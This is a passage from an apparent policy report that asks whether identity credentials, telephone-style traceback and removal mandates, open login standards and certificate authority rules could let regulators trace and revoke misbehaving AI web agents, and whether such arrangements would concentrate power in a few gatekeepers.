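If an agent carries its user's Credential, the user loses access when the agent misbehaves. This is fair to someone who told an agent to test stolen cards, but much less fair to a traveller whose agent floods a site because of the operator's programming error. The operator could fix the error but might never hear about it. Mozilla would also let an operator run its own Anchor and vouch for its agents, which would put more of the operator's reputation at stake.

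Like Cloudflare's trust bands, neither arrangement would catch the €210 booking.

Defenders reply that these systems have a narrower purpose. Rescorla and Barnes say they intentionally left out some uses to keep sites from discriminating against individual bots. A site can also combine a Credential with other evidence. For example, the hotel could let anonymous agents search for rooms and ask for a name and a card only when they book. Cloudflare would have large crawlers and AI platforms sign their requests, while protecting the anonymity of individuals' traffic. It also argues that refusing to build anonymous proofs wouldn't keep the web open, because "gates already exist" and sites would demand more logins and fingerprints.

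This reply is persuasive for ordinary browsing. A regulator rarely needs to know who looked up a room price, and a determined attacker wouldn't carry an honest identifier anyway. The reply is less persuasive when a reputable company's agent goes wrong. In the Medicare case, Services Australia would have had no one to call if the agent had carried an anonymous credential. Flanagan, despite her concern about privacy, says liability is perhaps the most compelling reason to identify an agent that does something consequential.

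Many agents also straddle Cloudflare's division between platforms and individuals. ChatGPT agent, for example, sends requests from a company's servers on behalf of one person. If it signs its requests, a site can trace them to OpenAI but can also discriminate against the agent. If it uses only its user's anonymous Credential, the site has no signature to trace.

### When a Moderator becomes a gatekeeper

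Mozilla itself warns that Moderators serving many sites could concentrate power, as companies that filter bots already do. When sites share a Moderator, how well a visitor behaves on one site affects their access to all of them. Schlesinger and colleagues add that large Moderators have an advantage because they see more of each visitor's behaviour and can apply one limit across more sites. Sites that want the best protection will therefore tend to choose the largest Moderators.

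As a safeguard, Mozilla would let each site pick its Moderator and each Moderator pick its Anchors, so newcomers wouldn't need a dominant company's permission to start. Mozilla accepts that this can't reverse the web's pull toward centralisation, but says it would avoid adding to the lock-in.

The choice may mean little to a small guesthouse that keeps Cloudflare's default settings. If Cloudflare became its Moderator, Cloudflare would decide which Anchors could vouch for the guesthouse's visitors. A new agent operator running its own Anchor would again need Cloudflare's approval to reach a large part of the web. Mozilla also worries that cautious sites will favour established Anchors if they can't judge new ones.

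Sites could also set stricter conditions for entry. Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove that someone has solved a CAPTCHA could later be used to prove that they have an approved device or an Apple or Google account. Sites could then exclude everyone else without learning anyone's name.

Anonymity also makes a wrong decision harder to appeal. An operator that Cloudflare removes from its Verified list can point to its entry and contest the evidence. If a Moderator wrongly declines to renew a traveller's Credential, the traveller can't ask for a review of their record, because the Moderator doesn't know which requests were theirs. The traveller would have to start again with another Endorsement or, without one, go back to a CAPTCHA or a login.

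## Does a legal mandate give regulators control? Evidence from telephone networks

When governments have backed standards for computer and phone networks, the results suggest that a regulator's power depends more on who can refuse a connection than on which format the law favours. Requiring agents to identify themselves may therefore not be enough for a government to trace and stop them, though supporters of public registers expect it to be.

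### OSI had official backing, but TCP/IP had users

In the 1980s, two sets of protocols competed to link the world's computers. TCP/IP grew out of ARPANET, a research network funded by the US Department of Defense. Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) came from two international standards bodies. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) recounts that OSI had the support of the European Community, national telephone administrations and large computer makers such as IBM.

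OSI's committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone built the software. They had to reconcile many competing interests, and the specifications became so complex that manufacturers struggled to make products that worked together. The IETF, which maintained TCP/IP, required working software with each proposal and revised the text as engineers tested it. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were organising their work by email over TCP/IP.

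To promote OSI, the US government required federal agencies from 1990 to specify it when they bought new network equipment. But agencies could buy products that supported both OSI and TCP/IP and keep using TCP/IP, which already connected them to universities and research laboratories. The government dropped the requirement in 1995, and Europe's mandates faded too. By then the web ran on TCP/IP, which nobody could realistically replace.

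An earlier order had worked much better. On 1 January 1983, ARPANET's managers permanently disabled its older protocol, so every computer on the network had to use TCP/IP or lose its connection. They could enforce the change because they ran the network, whereas the officials who favoured OSI could not disconnect anyone.

TCP/IP's victory also left governments with a network on which messages were hard to trace. It could not verify the source address on a message, so an attacker could pretend to be a trusted computer. Bucknall and colleagues warn that agent protocols could repeat the mistake of leaving security until later, and could do so much faster. MCP had about 70,000 servers some 15 months after its launch, while the internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of computers.

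### Europe chose GSM, but operators kept the keys

European governments had more success with mobile phones. In 1982, their telephone administrations set up a group to design a common digital system, which became GSM. In 1987, operators from 13 countries agreed to introduce it, and a European directive reserved radio frequencies for it. Reserving frequencies gave governments more influence than a purchasing rule, because nobody can run a mobile network without them. The first commercial GSM network opened in Finland in 1991.

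The United States let carriers choose their network standard. CDMA, a rival system from the American company Qualcomm, became an industry standard there in 1993. Sprint and the companies that later formed Verizon built CDMA networks, while other carriers chose GSM or a third system. CDMA remained competitive in the US for years, but GSM had a continent-wide market from the start. GSM passed one billion subscribers in 2004 and two billion in 2006, when it had roughly four-fifths of the world market. Verizon switched off its CDMA network at the end of 2022, long after CDMA and GSM carriers had moved to a common fourth-generation standard.

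Operators still controlled who could use their networks after Europe chose how phones would connect. A GSM phone needs a SIM card, which holds a subscriber number and a secret key that the subscriber's operator also keeps. When the phone tries to connect, the network sends it a random number. The SIM uses the key and this number to compute a reply, which the network compares with the operator's own result. The operator can cut off a subscriber by barring the account. This also works abroad, because a foreign network checks with the home operator before it admits a visiting phone.

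American CDMA carriers usually stored the subscriber's identity in the phone itself, so a customer with a new phone needed the carrier to activate it. A GSM customer could move the SIM instead, unless the operator had locked the phone. In both systems, though, the carrier decided whether the account worked.

Whether the police could find the person behind a phone number depended on separate laws about what operators must record, not on GSM. Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM, but Britain doesn't for prepaid ones, even though the cards work the same way. A government could likewise choose the format of agents' credentials and still have no right to learn who received them from a private issuer.

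### Blocking the phone instead of the subscriber

A thief can put a new SIM in a stolen phone, so operators also keep blocklists of devices. Every mobile phone has an IMEI, a 15-digit number that identifies the handset. When a phone connects, the network can request this number and refuse service if the number is blocklisted. Operators share their lists through the GSMA, their trade association, so other networks can block the phone too.

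The weakness is that the phone reports its own identifying number, the IMEI. Someone with the right software can change the IMEI on many phones, or copy one from a phone that nobody has reported stolen. If an operator blocks the copied IMEI, it may cut off the honest owner too. A thief can also export the phone to a country where operators don't check the list of stolen phones. Britain made it a crime in 2002 to change an IMEI without the manufacturer's consent, so police can charge people who do it, but the law doesn't help networks detect a false IMEI.

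An agent that reports its own serial number would have the same problem. A signature is harder to copy because the private key never leaves its holder. The US has tried using signatures on phone calls.

### How a carrier signs a call

For years, robocallers (people who place automated calls with recorded or artificial voices) could display almost any number on the recipient's phone, a practice called spoofing. Congress responded with the TRACED Act, which became law on 30 December 2019. The act led the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to require STIR/SHAKEN, a system of signed calls. Large carriers had to adopt it on their internet-based networks by 30 June 2021, and the last major deadline for other carriers came two years later.

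STIR is a set of IETF protocols for signing caller information, and SHAKEN is the phone industry's specification for using them. A signed call goes through four steps:

1. The caller's provider decides how much it knows about the caller and chooses an attestation level, A, B or C.
2. It puts the level, the calling number and other details in a small data token, signs the token and attaches it to the call.
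3. Any carriers in between pass the token along.
4. The recipient's provider fetches the signer's certificate, checks the signature and can use the result to decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

The levels do carry some information. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) gives the share of robocalls at each level, using data from hundreds of providers that buy the company's anti-robocall software.

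| Level | What the signing provider vouches for | Robocalls among calls at this level |
|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and that the customer may use the number | 1.6% |
| B | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer may use the number | 3.8% |
| C | It knows only where the call entered its network | 7.8% |

A call with a C was thus about five times as likely to be a robocall as a call with an A. But even a correct A doesn't mean the caller is honest, since a fraudster can rent a number and use it under a real account.

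The recipient's provider also needs a reason to trust the signer. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a notice of proposed rules from May, describes the chain of bodies that vouch for signers. An industry-run Governance Authority sets the conditions for granting and revoking the right to sign, and it chooses a Policy Administrator, currently iconectiv. The Policy Administrator gives each eligible provider a code token and approves the certification authorities, of which there were 11 in April. A provider shows its code token to one of these authorities and receives a certificate. Certificates expire, so the provider needs a valid code token each time it renews.

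The Governance Authority can therefore revoke a provider's right to sign, but the provider stays on the network because carriers may still accept unsigned calls. The FCC has proposed to forbid carriers from accepting them on internet-based networks. Some carriers also don't act on revocations. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that investigators found a small number of providers still signing calls with revoked certificates.

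### Tracing a call back to its source

A signature identifies the provider that signed the call, which may not be the one that served the caller. Investigators find the caller by asking each provider in turn who passed it the call, starting with the recipient's provider. The Industry Traceback Group, led by the trade association USTelecom, does this under FCC oversight. Every provider must reply within 24 hours.

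In a letter to the FCC, the Industry Traceback Group (2025) counted 5,014 tracebacks in 2024. Of these, 3,606 concerned suspected unlawful robocalls and the rest concerned live scam calls. The robocalls passed through an average of 4.9 steps between carriers, so a traceback could take about five days if every carrier took the full 24 hours it is allowed. Each traceback starts from a sample call, which may represent a campaign of millions of calls.

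In 69% of completed tracebacks, the provider warned the caller or closed the account, down from 84% the year before. Seventy-seven providers ignored at least three requests each. Police, regulators and others sent the group 330 subpoenas and similar demands, up from 198.

A 2024 case shows that a traceback can identify a caller even when the signature is wrong. Two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice encouraged them not to vote. The displayed number belonged to a local political operative who had nothing to do with the calls. The carrier Lingo Telecom had signed them with an A, which falsely confirmed the displayed number. Investigators still traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer, and the FCC fined him $6 million. Lingo settled with the FCC over its signatures.

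However, the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025) states that the government collected no penalties in 2024 under the law that covers robocalls and spoofing. In December 2024, the FCC referred Kramer's unpaid fine to the Department of Justice.

### Removing a carrier from the database

The FCC can punish a voice provider faster by removing it from the Robocall Mitigation Database than by fining it. Every provider must file a certification in the database explaining how it signs calls and keeps illegal ones off its network. Other providers may accept calls only from companies in the database, so if the FCC removes a company, they must all stop taking its calls, even if it signs them.

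The FCC used this power on a large scale in August 2025. On 6 August, the FCC (2025) removed 185 providers that had ignored warnings about their filings and had apparently taken part in illegal robocall campaigns or failed to help investigators. On 25 August it removed more than 1,200 others, again for deficient filings, and gave other carriers two business days to stop accepting calls from this second group. The two rounds removed about 13.7% of all certifications on file, according to TransNexus' *FCC removes over 1,200 more deficient RMDs* (2025).

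The number of removals overstates how many robocallers the FCC stopped. A faulty filing breaks the rules but doesn't prove that the provider carried illegal calls. Removing a provider can also cut off service to its honest customers. The FCC has since issued more targeted orders. *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* (Keith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCC told carriers to block a single company that had failed to deal with suspected illegal calls and to correct its certification. On 13 November, the FCC cut off eight providers for ignoring traceback requests, according to Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026).

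An order to all carriers can work very quickly. Rupy (2026), in *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy*, told Congress that a campaign selling car warranties made more than 5 billion calls in three months of 2021. When the FCC later directed every US provider to act against these calls, they fell by 80% within 24 hours. Rupy helped to develop the traceback group and has an interest in its reputation, but it is hard to attribute such a sudden drop to anything other than the order.

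### How signatures disappear or mislead

STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based phone networks. If a call crosses an older circuit, it usually loses its token and reaches the recipient's provider unsigned. This is a major reason so many calls still arrive unsigned more than five years after the first deadline. In August 2026, 54.8% of the calls reaching TransNexus's customers were signed, the highest share the company had recorded. The share was 38.0% eleven months earlier, according to TransNexus's *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025).

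Large carriers sign a much higher share of the calls they exchange with each other. TNS (2025), a company that sells call-analysis services, found that seven of them signed 84% of these calls in the first half of 2025. Smaller carriers are more likely to have old equipment, and they may not recover the cost of replacing it from customers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* suggests that some providers may deliberately send calls over older circuits to "launder their identity" from calls they have signed.

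A signature can also reach the recipient intact but mislead them, because the signer wrongly gave the call an A. In August 2026, the ten signers with the highest shares of robocalls gave an A to 71% of the calls they signed. Some of those As may have been correct, but in 2025 investigators found about 75 tracebacks in which a spoofed number had an A. They also found about 1,000 tracebacks in which a carrier further along the route had signed the call with an A or a B, although it had no direct relationship with the caller. In some cases, the signer did not appear in the call's path.

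Providers have little reason to be strict because they earn money from the calls they carry, while scam losses fall on the people who answer. The FCC's May notice cites an analysis by the conferencing company ZipDX in which 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it examined. Other carriers could have refused to do business with these companies, but many did not. One small provider, SK Teleco, kept getting scam calls through even after repeated tracebacks had alerted the carriers that took its traffic.

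American law also can't make a provider in another country check its customers. For foreign calls, the FCC instead requires the gateway, the first US carrier to receive the call, to sign it if it arrives unsigned. The gateway often knows only which foreign company sent the call, so it can honestly give no higher than a C. Recipients then learn where the call entered the country but little about who made it.

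About half of tracebacks ended abroad in 2020, and fewer than 10% did in 2025, but these figures rely on providers' own statements about where they are based. Investigators found filings that used stolen company identities. They also found at least 30 new providers a month on average, most of which claimed to be American. A removed company can return under another name, much as a delisted agent can return from a new domain. The FCC is considering whether to vet companies before it lets them into the database.

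Other callers have moved onto mobile networks by using SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and turn internet calls into mobile calls. These calls appear to come from the mobile carrier's own subscribers, so they avoid the checks on calls from other networks. The Industry Traceback Group traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes in 2024. The move to SIM boxes may still be a partial success for enforcement. The group believes that they cost more than older methods, and Rupy points out that they generally need someone in the US to look after them, whom the police can arrest.

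### Fewer complaints, but still billions of robocalls

Americans still receive billions of robocalls a month. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* reports that the yearly total stayed between about 50 and 55 billion for five years, according to YouMail, which makes a call-blocking app. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports that the total later fell to 48.7 billion for the previous 12 months, the lowest 12-month total since November 2022. But ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026) reports 4.35 billion calls in July, more than 15% above the October 2025 low.

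These totals are a poor measure of the mandate's effect because they include legal calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FCC about deceptive caller ID are a closer measure, since signatures should make that deception harder. These complaints fell from 57,075 in 2021 to 29,180 in 2024, though some people may just have stopped complaining.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from signatures, because carriers were blocking more calls over the same period and the FCC was bringing cases. In the clearest success, against the car-warranty campaign, the decisive step was an order to refuse the calls.

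### What the law added, and what agents lack

A signature lets a carrier check who vouched for a call but gives it no reason to act on that information. The law gave carriers a reason by requiring them to answer traceback requests, including those about unsigned calls, and to refuse traffic from companies the FCC had removed from its database. A dishonest provider can lie in its signatures, but it still needs another carrier to deliver its calls, and that carrier risks being removed from the database too.

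This works because nobody can reach an ordinary American phone number without a carrier. The US requires every internet phone company to file in the database, though it does not license each one in advance. The database held 10,872 filings in April 2026, a manageable number for a regulator compared with 471 million phone connections. An agent doesn't need a carrier to vouch for it. The company that provides its internet connection usually can't read its encrypted requests, and no general law requires the hotel in Lisbon to turn away an agent that a regulator has struck off.

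The FCC also controls access to US phone numbers, which are scarce. *Fed up with robocalls?* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access to these numbers. A regulator could not ration agents' keys in this way, because anyone can create one instantly. Most countries also lack a gateway where a local company must take responsibility for each foreign agent that visits a website.

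The traceback duty would be easier to copy than the database. A law could require hosting companies, browsing services and model developers to record which customer sent each request, and to answer an authorised investigator within a day. With that rule, an investigator who had noticed OpenAI's agents at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare might have traced them through their browsing services after one or two enquiries, even if the agents had carried no identifier. The rule would not help trace someone running a downloaded model at home through a foreign service that ignores investigators' enquiries.

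A duty to refuse removed agents would have to fall on companies that can block many of them at once, such as Cloudflare and the large hosts. A regulator would then have effective power to revoke, at least over agents that depend on those companies. But the law would also make those companies harder to displace, because a small site that wanted to check agents for itself would have to follow every removal order or pay a company like Cloudflare to do it.

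## Does an open format keep power dispersed? Evidence from web logins and device attestation

Websites that accept outside logins mostly accept them from a few very large companies, even though the specifications behind today's "Sign in with Google" buttons are public and any company may build a login service that follows them. Supporters of open credentials for agents expect that if any organisation can issue a credential and any site can check it, no single company will decide which agents gain access. Website logins have tested a similar idea for more than 20 years.

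### Microsoft's Passport and its open rival

Passport, which Microsoft launched in 1999, let people sign in at any participating site with one name and password. Microsoft ran the service, so every participating site had to trust Microsoft. By December 2001, 200 million people were using Passport, according to *Microsoft and the Liberty Alliance* (Metz, 2001).

That September, Sun Microsystems and dozens of partners had announced the Liberty Alliance, whose members included Cisco, Sony, Vodafone and eBay. *Sun Unveils Open Alternative to Passport* (Fisher, 2001) describes it as a direct competitor to Passport with an open specification. Out-Law's *Sun leads Alliance to challenge Microsoft Passport* reports that several companies would hold users' sensitive data, whereas Passport left it all with Microsoft.

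Neither Passport nor Liberty became the web's common login. Microsoft tried to build My Services, a wider set of personal-data services, on Passport, but shelved it in April 2002 for lack of support, according to CRN's *Give Me Liberty*. Liberty's work contributed to SAML, a standard that employers and universities still use to log people in to outside services.

Consumer groups complained about Passport in July 2001, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged Microsoft with misrepresenting the service's privacy and security. The FTC announced a settlement in August 2002, in which Microsoft admitted no violation (FTC, 2002). InternetNews' *Microsoft Cuts Passport Deal With FTC* reports that Microsoft had kept a sign-in history for each user for a limited time. The FTC found no breach and imposed no fine, but it required independent security audits every two years for 20 years.

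The order covered Microsoft's promises and how it protected data. It did not require Passport sites to accept anyone else's logins. A regulator could supervise a dominant issuer of agent credentials in the same way, and operators would still need that issuer's approval.

### OpenID let users bring any provider

Brad Fitzpatrick, who founded the blogging site LiveJournal, created OpenID in 2005. In a presentation that August, Fitzpatrick (2005) described it as a system that "survives if companies turn evil or go out of business".

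A user's OpenID was a web address. The user typed it in on a site, and the site read the page at that address to find out which provider vouched for it. The site then sent the user's browser to the provider, which checked the user's login and returned a signed statement that the user controlled the address. The site didn't have to register with anyone. Someone with their own domain could change providers by editing their page and keep the same ID everywhere.

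Companies were more eager to issue OpenIDs than to accept them. AOL gave one to every subscriber, but Network Computing's *OpenID* found only 295 sites, most of them small, on the official list of sites that supported the specification.

W3C's *IdP Registration API*, a later proposal for browsers, cites earlier developers' experience that average users did not know what to do with the OpenID login box. Fitzpatrick said that OpenID proved who someone was but not that they were "a good person", and that spammers could run their own OpenID servers. A site that accepted every provider therefore also learned very little about whether to trust a new user.

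Facebook Connect, launched in 2008, let visitors log in to a site by clicking a button instead of filling in a box. Most visitors already had a Facebook account and were often logged in to it, so they had nothing to type or look up. Facebook could also give the site personal information that the visitor agreed to share.

The industry later settled on open specifications for these buttons. OAuth 2.0 came out in 2012, and OpenID Connect followed in 2014 with a standard way to tell the site who the user is. Ghasemisharif, Ramesh and colleagues (2018), in *O Single Sign-Off, Where Art Thou?*, describe the usual steps:

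1. The user clicks a button, and the site sends the browser to the login provider.
2. The provider checks that the user is logged in and asks for consent to share information, unless the user has already given it.
3. The provider sends the browser back to the site with a one-time code.
4. The site's server exchanges the code for an ID token, which contains a string that identifies the user at that provider.

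A site normally has to register with a login provider before it can accept that provider's logins. Willison, a software developer, found that a login tool for GitHub needed a separate registration for each new site, which OpenID had not required. OpenID Connect includes an optional way for sites to register automatically, but the largest login providers have generally not offered it.

Registration gives the provider power over sites as well as users. Google says it will block an app that breaks its policies from using Sign in with Google until the developer fixes the problem. Sites choose which providers' login buttons to show, so a new provider can follow the specification and still have no site that accepts it.

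### A few buttons instead of an open box

Three studies using different methods show how few providers benefited. Vapen, Carlsson and colleagues (*Third-party Identity Management Usage on the Web*, 2014) sampled sites from the million most popular in 2012. Ghasemisharif and colleagues crawled the top million in 2017. Westers, Wich and colleagues (*SSO-Monitor*, 2023) examined the top 10,000 in 2022 but looked only for Google, Facebook and Apple logins. The percentages below are shares of the sites that accepted an outside login, and many sites offered more than one.

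| Study and year measured | Sites with outside login | Facebook | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vapen and colleagues, 2012 | 1,865 | 69% | 13% | Twitter 20%, any OpenID provider 5% |
| Ghasemisharif and colleagues, 2017 | 57,555 | 73% | 44% | Twitter 21% |
| Westers and colleagues, 2022 | 1,632 | 70% | 86% | Apple 29% |

By 2012, about 15 times as many sites offered Facebook login as offered the open box. Vapen's crawler missed many logins, so the proportions are more reliable than the totals. Google's rise between the studies may be partly due to their different samples.

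The web's general tendency to favour big companies doesn't fully explain the pattern. Vapen and colleagues compared login providers with the outside companies that deliver images and other content to sites. In half of the content relationships, the provider's popularity rank was at least four times better than the site's, versus about a thousand times better for logins.

A login provider is useful to a site only if many of the site's visitors already have an account with that provider. *Influences of Displaying Permission-related Information on Web Single Sign-On Login Decisions* describes a 2023 experiment in which 110 of 200 people initially chose an outside login over a password, and 81% of those 110 picked Google. Common reasons were that they already used Gmail or another Google service and stayed logged in.

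Apple did break into the web login market. It launched its login service in 2019, and three years later the service was on 29% of the sites in Westers and colleagues' study. But Apple also controlled the iPhone's app store, so it could require many apps with rival login buttons to offer its own, which a small provider could not do.

According to W3C's proposal, login pages have limited space, so sites pick between two and five large providers. Under the proposal, the browser would remember which providers a user has, and a site could ask for "any" of them without listing them. Sites have yet to join the effort, according to the proposal. In *Intent to Prototype*, Peña Moreno (2025) announced a trial version for Chrome, but the makers of the Firefox and Safari engines had not yet given a position.

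It also depends on Google's willingness to maintain FedCM, Chrome's built-in login interface. FedCM is safe for now. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) examines ten browser interfaces from one Google programme and reports that the company planned to keep only four, including FedCM.

### When a provider closes an account

Someone whose Google account is disabled loses their email and, according to Google's *Your account is disabled*, can no longer use Sign in with Google to log in to other sites. They can appeal, but only Google decides whether to restore the account.

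A mistaken account closure can be hard to fix. *Compromised Apple Gift Card Leads to Apple Account Lockout* (TidBITS, December 2025) describes how Paris Buttfield-Addison, a developer and Apple customer for nearly 30 years, was locked out of his Apple account after he tried to redeem a $500 gift card from a well-known retailer. He said his devices could no longer sync or update properly. Apple resolved the case after he wrote about it publicly, but that may not work for a customer with a smaller audience.

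How much a user loses when a login account is closed depends on whether each site offers another way to log in. Of 29 websites that Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested with Facebook login, 27 also supported passwords, so a user who had set a password could log in without Facebook. Many people never set one, though, and a password reset won't help if the message goes to a closed Gmail account.

A provider that can shut someone out also can't reliably revoke access it has already granted. After a login, the site usually puts its own cookie in the browser and stops checking with the provider. If a thief uses a stolen Facebook account to enter other sites, the thief may stay logged in to those sites even after the owner recovers the account. Ghasemisharif and colleagues tested 95 sites and apps and found that 89.5% gave users no way to end active sessions. They proposed a "single sign-off" that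 would revoke access to every linked account. Self-contained agent tokens have the same weakness.

### Passkeys removed the login company but not the platform

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of keys. As Bhardwaj and Sastry (2026) explain in *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild*, the user's device or password manager creates a separate pair for each site and gives the site only the public key. At login, the site sends a random challenge. The user unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge with the private key. The signature works only for the site's real domain, so a look-alike site can't use it.

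The specifications come from W3C and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group, and any site can adopt them without registering with Apple or Google. Neither company has to approve each login, whereas Google does when someone uses its sign-in button.

But people own several devices and sometimes lose them, so passkeys need copying. Apple's iCloud Keychain and Google Password Manager copy them through encrypted cloud storage, as do independent managers such as 1Password. At first, users who changed managers generally had to make a new passkey at every site. The FIDO Alliance published draft specifications for moving passkeys in October 2024, two years after the big platforms introduced passkeys, and Apple added transfers between participating apps in 2025. This makes it easier to leave a manager if both managers support the transfer and the user can still open the old one.

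The specifications also allow device attestation, which means that a device creating a passkey can include signed evidence of what kind of device or passkey manager made it. An employer might use this to require approved security keys. Sites don't receive this evidence by default, which helps new passkey managers compete. If many sites began to require it, they could reject an unfamiliar manager while still following the open specification.

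The FIDO Alliance (2026) estimated in May that 5 billion passkeys were in use, up from 3 billion the year before (Mobile ID World, *FIDO Alliance Reports 3 Billion Passkeys in Use*). In the alliance's online survey of 11,000 people in ten countries, 75% had enabled at least one passkey and 49% used them regularly when available.

Sites have been slower to adopt passkeys. Bhardwaj and Sastry found them at 11.3% of the sites they scanned from the top 100,000, and most of those still offered passwords too. Their count includes sites that get passkeys only indirectly, through a login provider, and about 75% of the counted sites had Google's login button. When someone logs in to a shop through Google, the shop can't tell whether they used a passkey or a password to log in to Google. For many sites, the quickest way to offer passkeys, an open technology, was to rely on Google, which already dominated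 the older login technology.

### Who decides which browser is acceptable

Device attestation gives platform owners more direct power when sites use it to decide who may visit. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022 to spare people CAPTCHAs. Apple checks that a request comes from a genuine device in good standing, and a separate issuer signs a token that the site accepts instead of a CAPTCHA. The tokens use Privacy Pass, the open protocol that PACT builds on, so they keep the visitor anonymous.

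Mozilla praises that privacy but objects that a token shows the site that its visitor is "locked into Apple's rules for what counts as acceptable software". Opening the system to more companies would be difficult because the user's privacy depends on the company that checks the device and the company that issues the token not combining their records. It is reasonable to expect this of a few known companies, but not of anyone who wants to join. The protocol's openness therefore does little to widen the choice of who can vouch for a visitor.

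Google's Web Environment Integrity (WEI), proposed in 2023, would have gone further. A site would ask the browser for proof of the environment it was running in, and the browser would pass the request to an "attester". The attester would sign a verdict on the browser, operating system and device, and the site would decide whether to let the visitor in. According to 9to5Google, Google wanted to help sites detect fake engagement, bulk account creation, cheating in games and password guessing.

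The attester, probably Google on Android phones, would therefore have chosen which devices and systems to approve, and each site would have chosen which browsers to accept. Mozilla argues that building a new browser would have become "virtually impossible" if sites had adopted lists of approved browsers.

Developers objected as soon as Google's engineers announced the prototype. In the discussion under *Intent to Prototype* (2023), one complained that the proposal would let site owners control users' behaviour. That developer had a rooted phone, one with the maker's restrictions removed, and feared losing access to the web despite being a legitimate user. Other critics compared the plan to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and music.

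Google (2023) said in November that it had heard the feedback and that the Chrome team was no longer considering WEI. It planned to test a narrower check for web content shown inside Android apps.

Apple's attestation tokens outlasted Google's Web Environment Integrity (WEI) proposal. *Google Abandons Web Environment Integrity API* (2023) quotes Thomas Claburn calling Apple's tokens arguably less worrying because Safari had a far smaller share of the browser market than Chrome. A site that required Apple's tokens would lose most of its visitors, while one that required WEI approval could have kept most of its audience. Market share therefore probably mattered as much as the technical design.

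The outcome is mildly encouraging for people who worry about agent standards, since public objections seem to have stopped a company as powerful as Google. But Google stopped before any site depended on the system, and the decision was still its own.

### What kept choice alive

Email has preserved choice better than login buttons have. According to W3C's proposal, sites accept an address from any provider without approving the provider or registering with it. People can also use their own domain and move it to another email company, or run their own server. Email is less convenient, though, because the user has to find a message and click a link or copy a code.

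OpenID offered much the same freedom to choose a provider as email, so that freedom wasn't enough to keep power dispersed. It mattered more that sites already needed an email address to contact people, and that everyone knew how to type one. People were also protected by having a password at the site, which let them in when their login provider didn't, and by using an address on their own domain, which let them change providers without changing their ID. Publishing the format did little for small providers once sites could choose whose logins to accept.

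One cause of concentration should be weaker for agents, because software can present a credential from an unfamiliar issuer without confusing anyone, and a hotel doesn't need to fit 50 login buttons on its page. But the hotel still has to decide whether to trust the issuer, a problem OpenID didn't solve. If it accepts only the four issuers that most agents already use, a small operator with a valid credential from a fifth can't book a room.

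An open agent standard would therefore give operators more choice if it let them keep their identifier when they change issuers. Sites could also help by keeping another way to admit agents whose issuer has dropped them. Both features need to be in common use before one issuer becomes dominant, because a dominant issuer has little reason to add them.

### Did concentration make logins safer?

Defenders of the big providers can argue that users got better security in exchange for less choice. When attackers stole passwords for 1.4 million accounts at Gawker Media in December 2010, people who had logged in through Facebook or Twitter had no Gawker password to steal, as *Whatever happened to OpenID* recounts. A small site also can't match Google's spending on detecting break-ins.

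A large provider can also raise standards across many sites. Westers and colleagues found 590 logins that still used an outdated OAuth method that exposes sensitive data in the browser. None used Apple, but 314 used Facebook and 276 used Google. Those two companies were large enough to end the practice but evidently didn't have enough reason to.

Concentration also makes each failure larger. In 2017, Ghasemisharif and colleagues found that Facebook's iPhone apps sometimes sent login cookies without encryption. Over about four months, one university's wireless network carried 5,729 distinct exposed cookies. Anyone who captured one could take over the Facebook account, and 93 of the 95 sites and apps studied didn't consistently ask for the Facebook password again before letting the attacker in. Accidents spread the same way. According to Apple (2025), a single wrong web address in a configuration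 file disrupted Sign in with Apple on 12 June 2025.

Passkeys suggest that much of the security of web logins doesn't require a dominant provider. They resist phishing because each signature is tied to one site, and this works just as well with a small password manager as with Apple's. The large platforms contributed distribution by putting passkeys on billions of devices that people already owned. Their reach is a good reason to want them to support an agent standard, but not to let them decide whose agents may use it.

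## Who can withdraw trust, and does it work? Evidence from web certificates

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla already decide which organisations may vouch for websites. Each includes a list of approved certificate issuers in its browser or operating system, and few people change it. These companies have removed several issuers that broke the rules, but they have had much less success cancelling individual certificates.

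### How a browser decides that a site is genuine

A browser that opens a hotel's site needs evidence that it has reached the hotel and not an impostor. The hotel supplies this with a certificate, a credential that links its domain name to a public key:

1. The hotel creates a pair of keys and applies to a certificate authority, an organisation that issues certificates.
2. The authority checks that the hotel controls the domain, and then signs a certificate containing the domain, the public key and an expiry date.
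3. The hotel's server sends the certificate to each visiting browser and proves that it holds the matching private key.
4. The browser follows the signatures from the certificate up to a root certificate on its list. If they don't lead to a trusted root, or if the name or date is wrong, the browser shows a full-page warning.

In general, any authority on the list can vouch for any domain. A small Dutch authority could sign a certificate for google.com, and most browsers would accept it. Every site's security therefore depends on the least careful authority.

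The CA/Browser Forum, whose members are certificate authorities and browser makers, writes common rules called the Baseline Requirements. A new rule needs the support of two-thirds of the authorities that vote and a majority of the browser makers. But a browser maker can also impose a rule alone. In 2019 the authorities voted down a plan to cut the maximum lifetime of certificates to about 13 months. Apple then announced that, from September 2020, Safari would reject new certificates with longer lifetimes. The authorities complied because few sites would buy a certificate that failed on iPhones.

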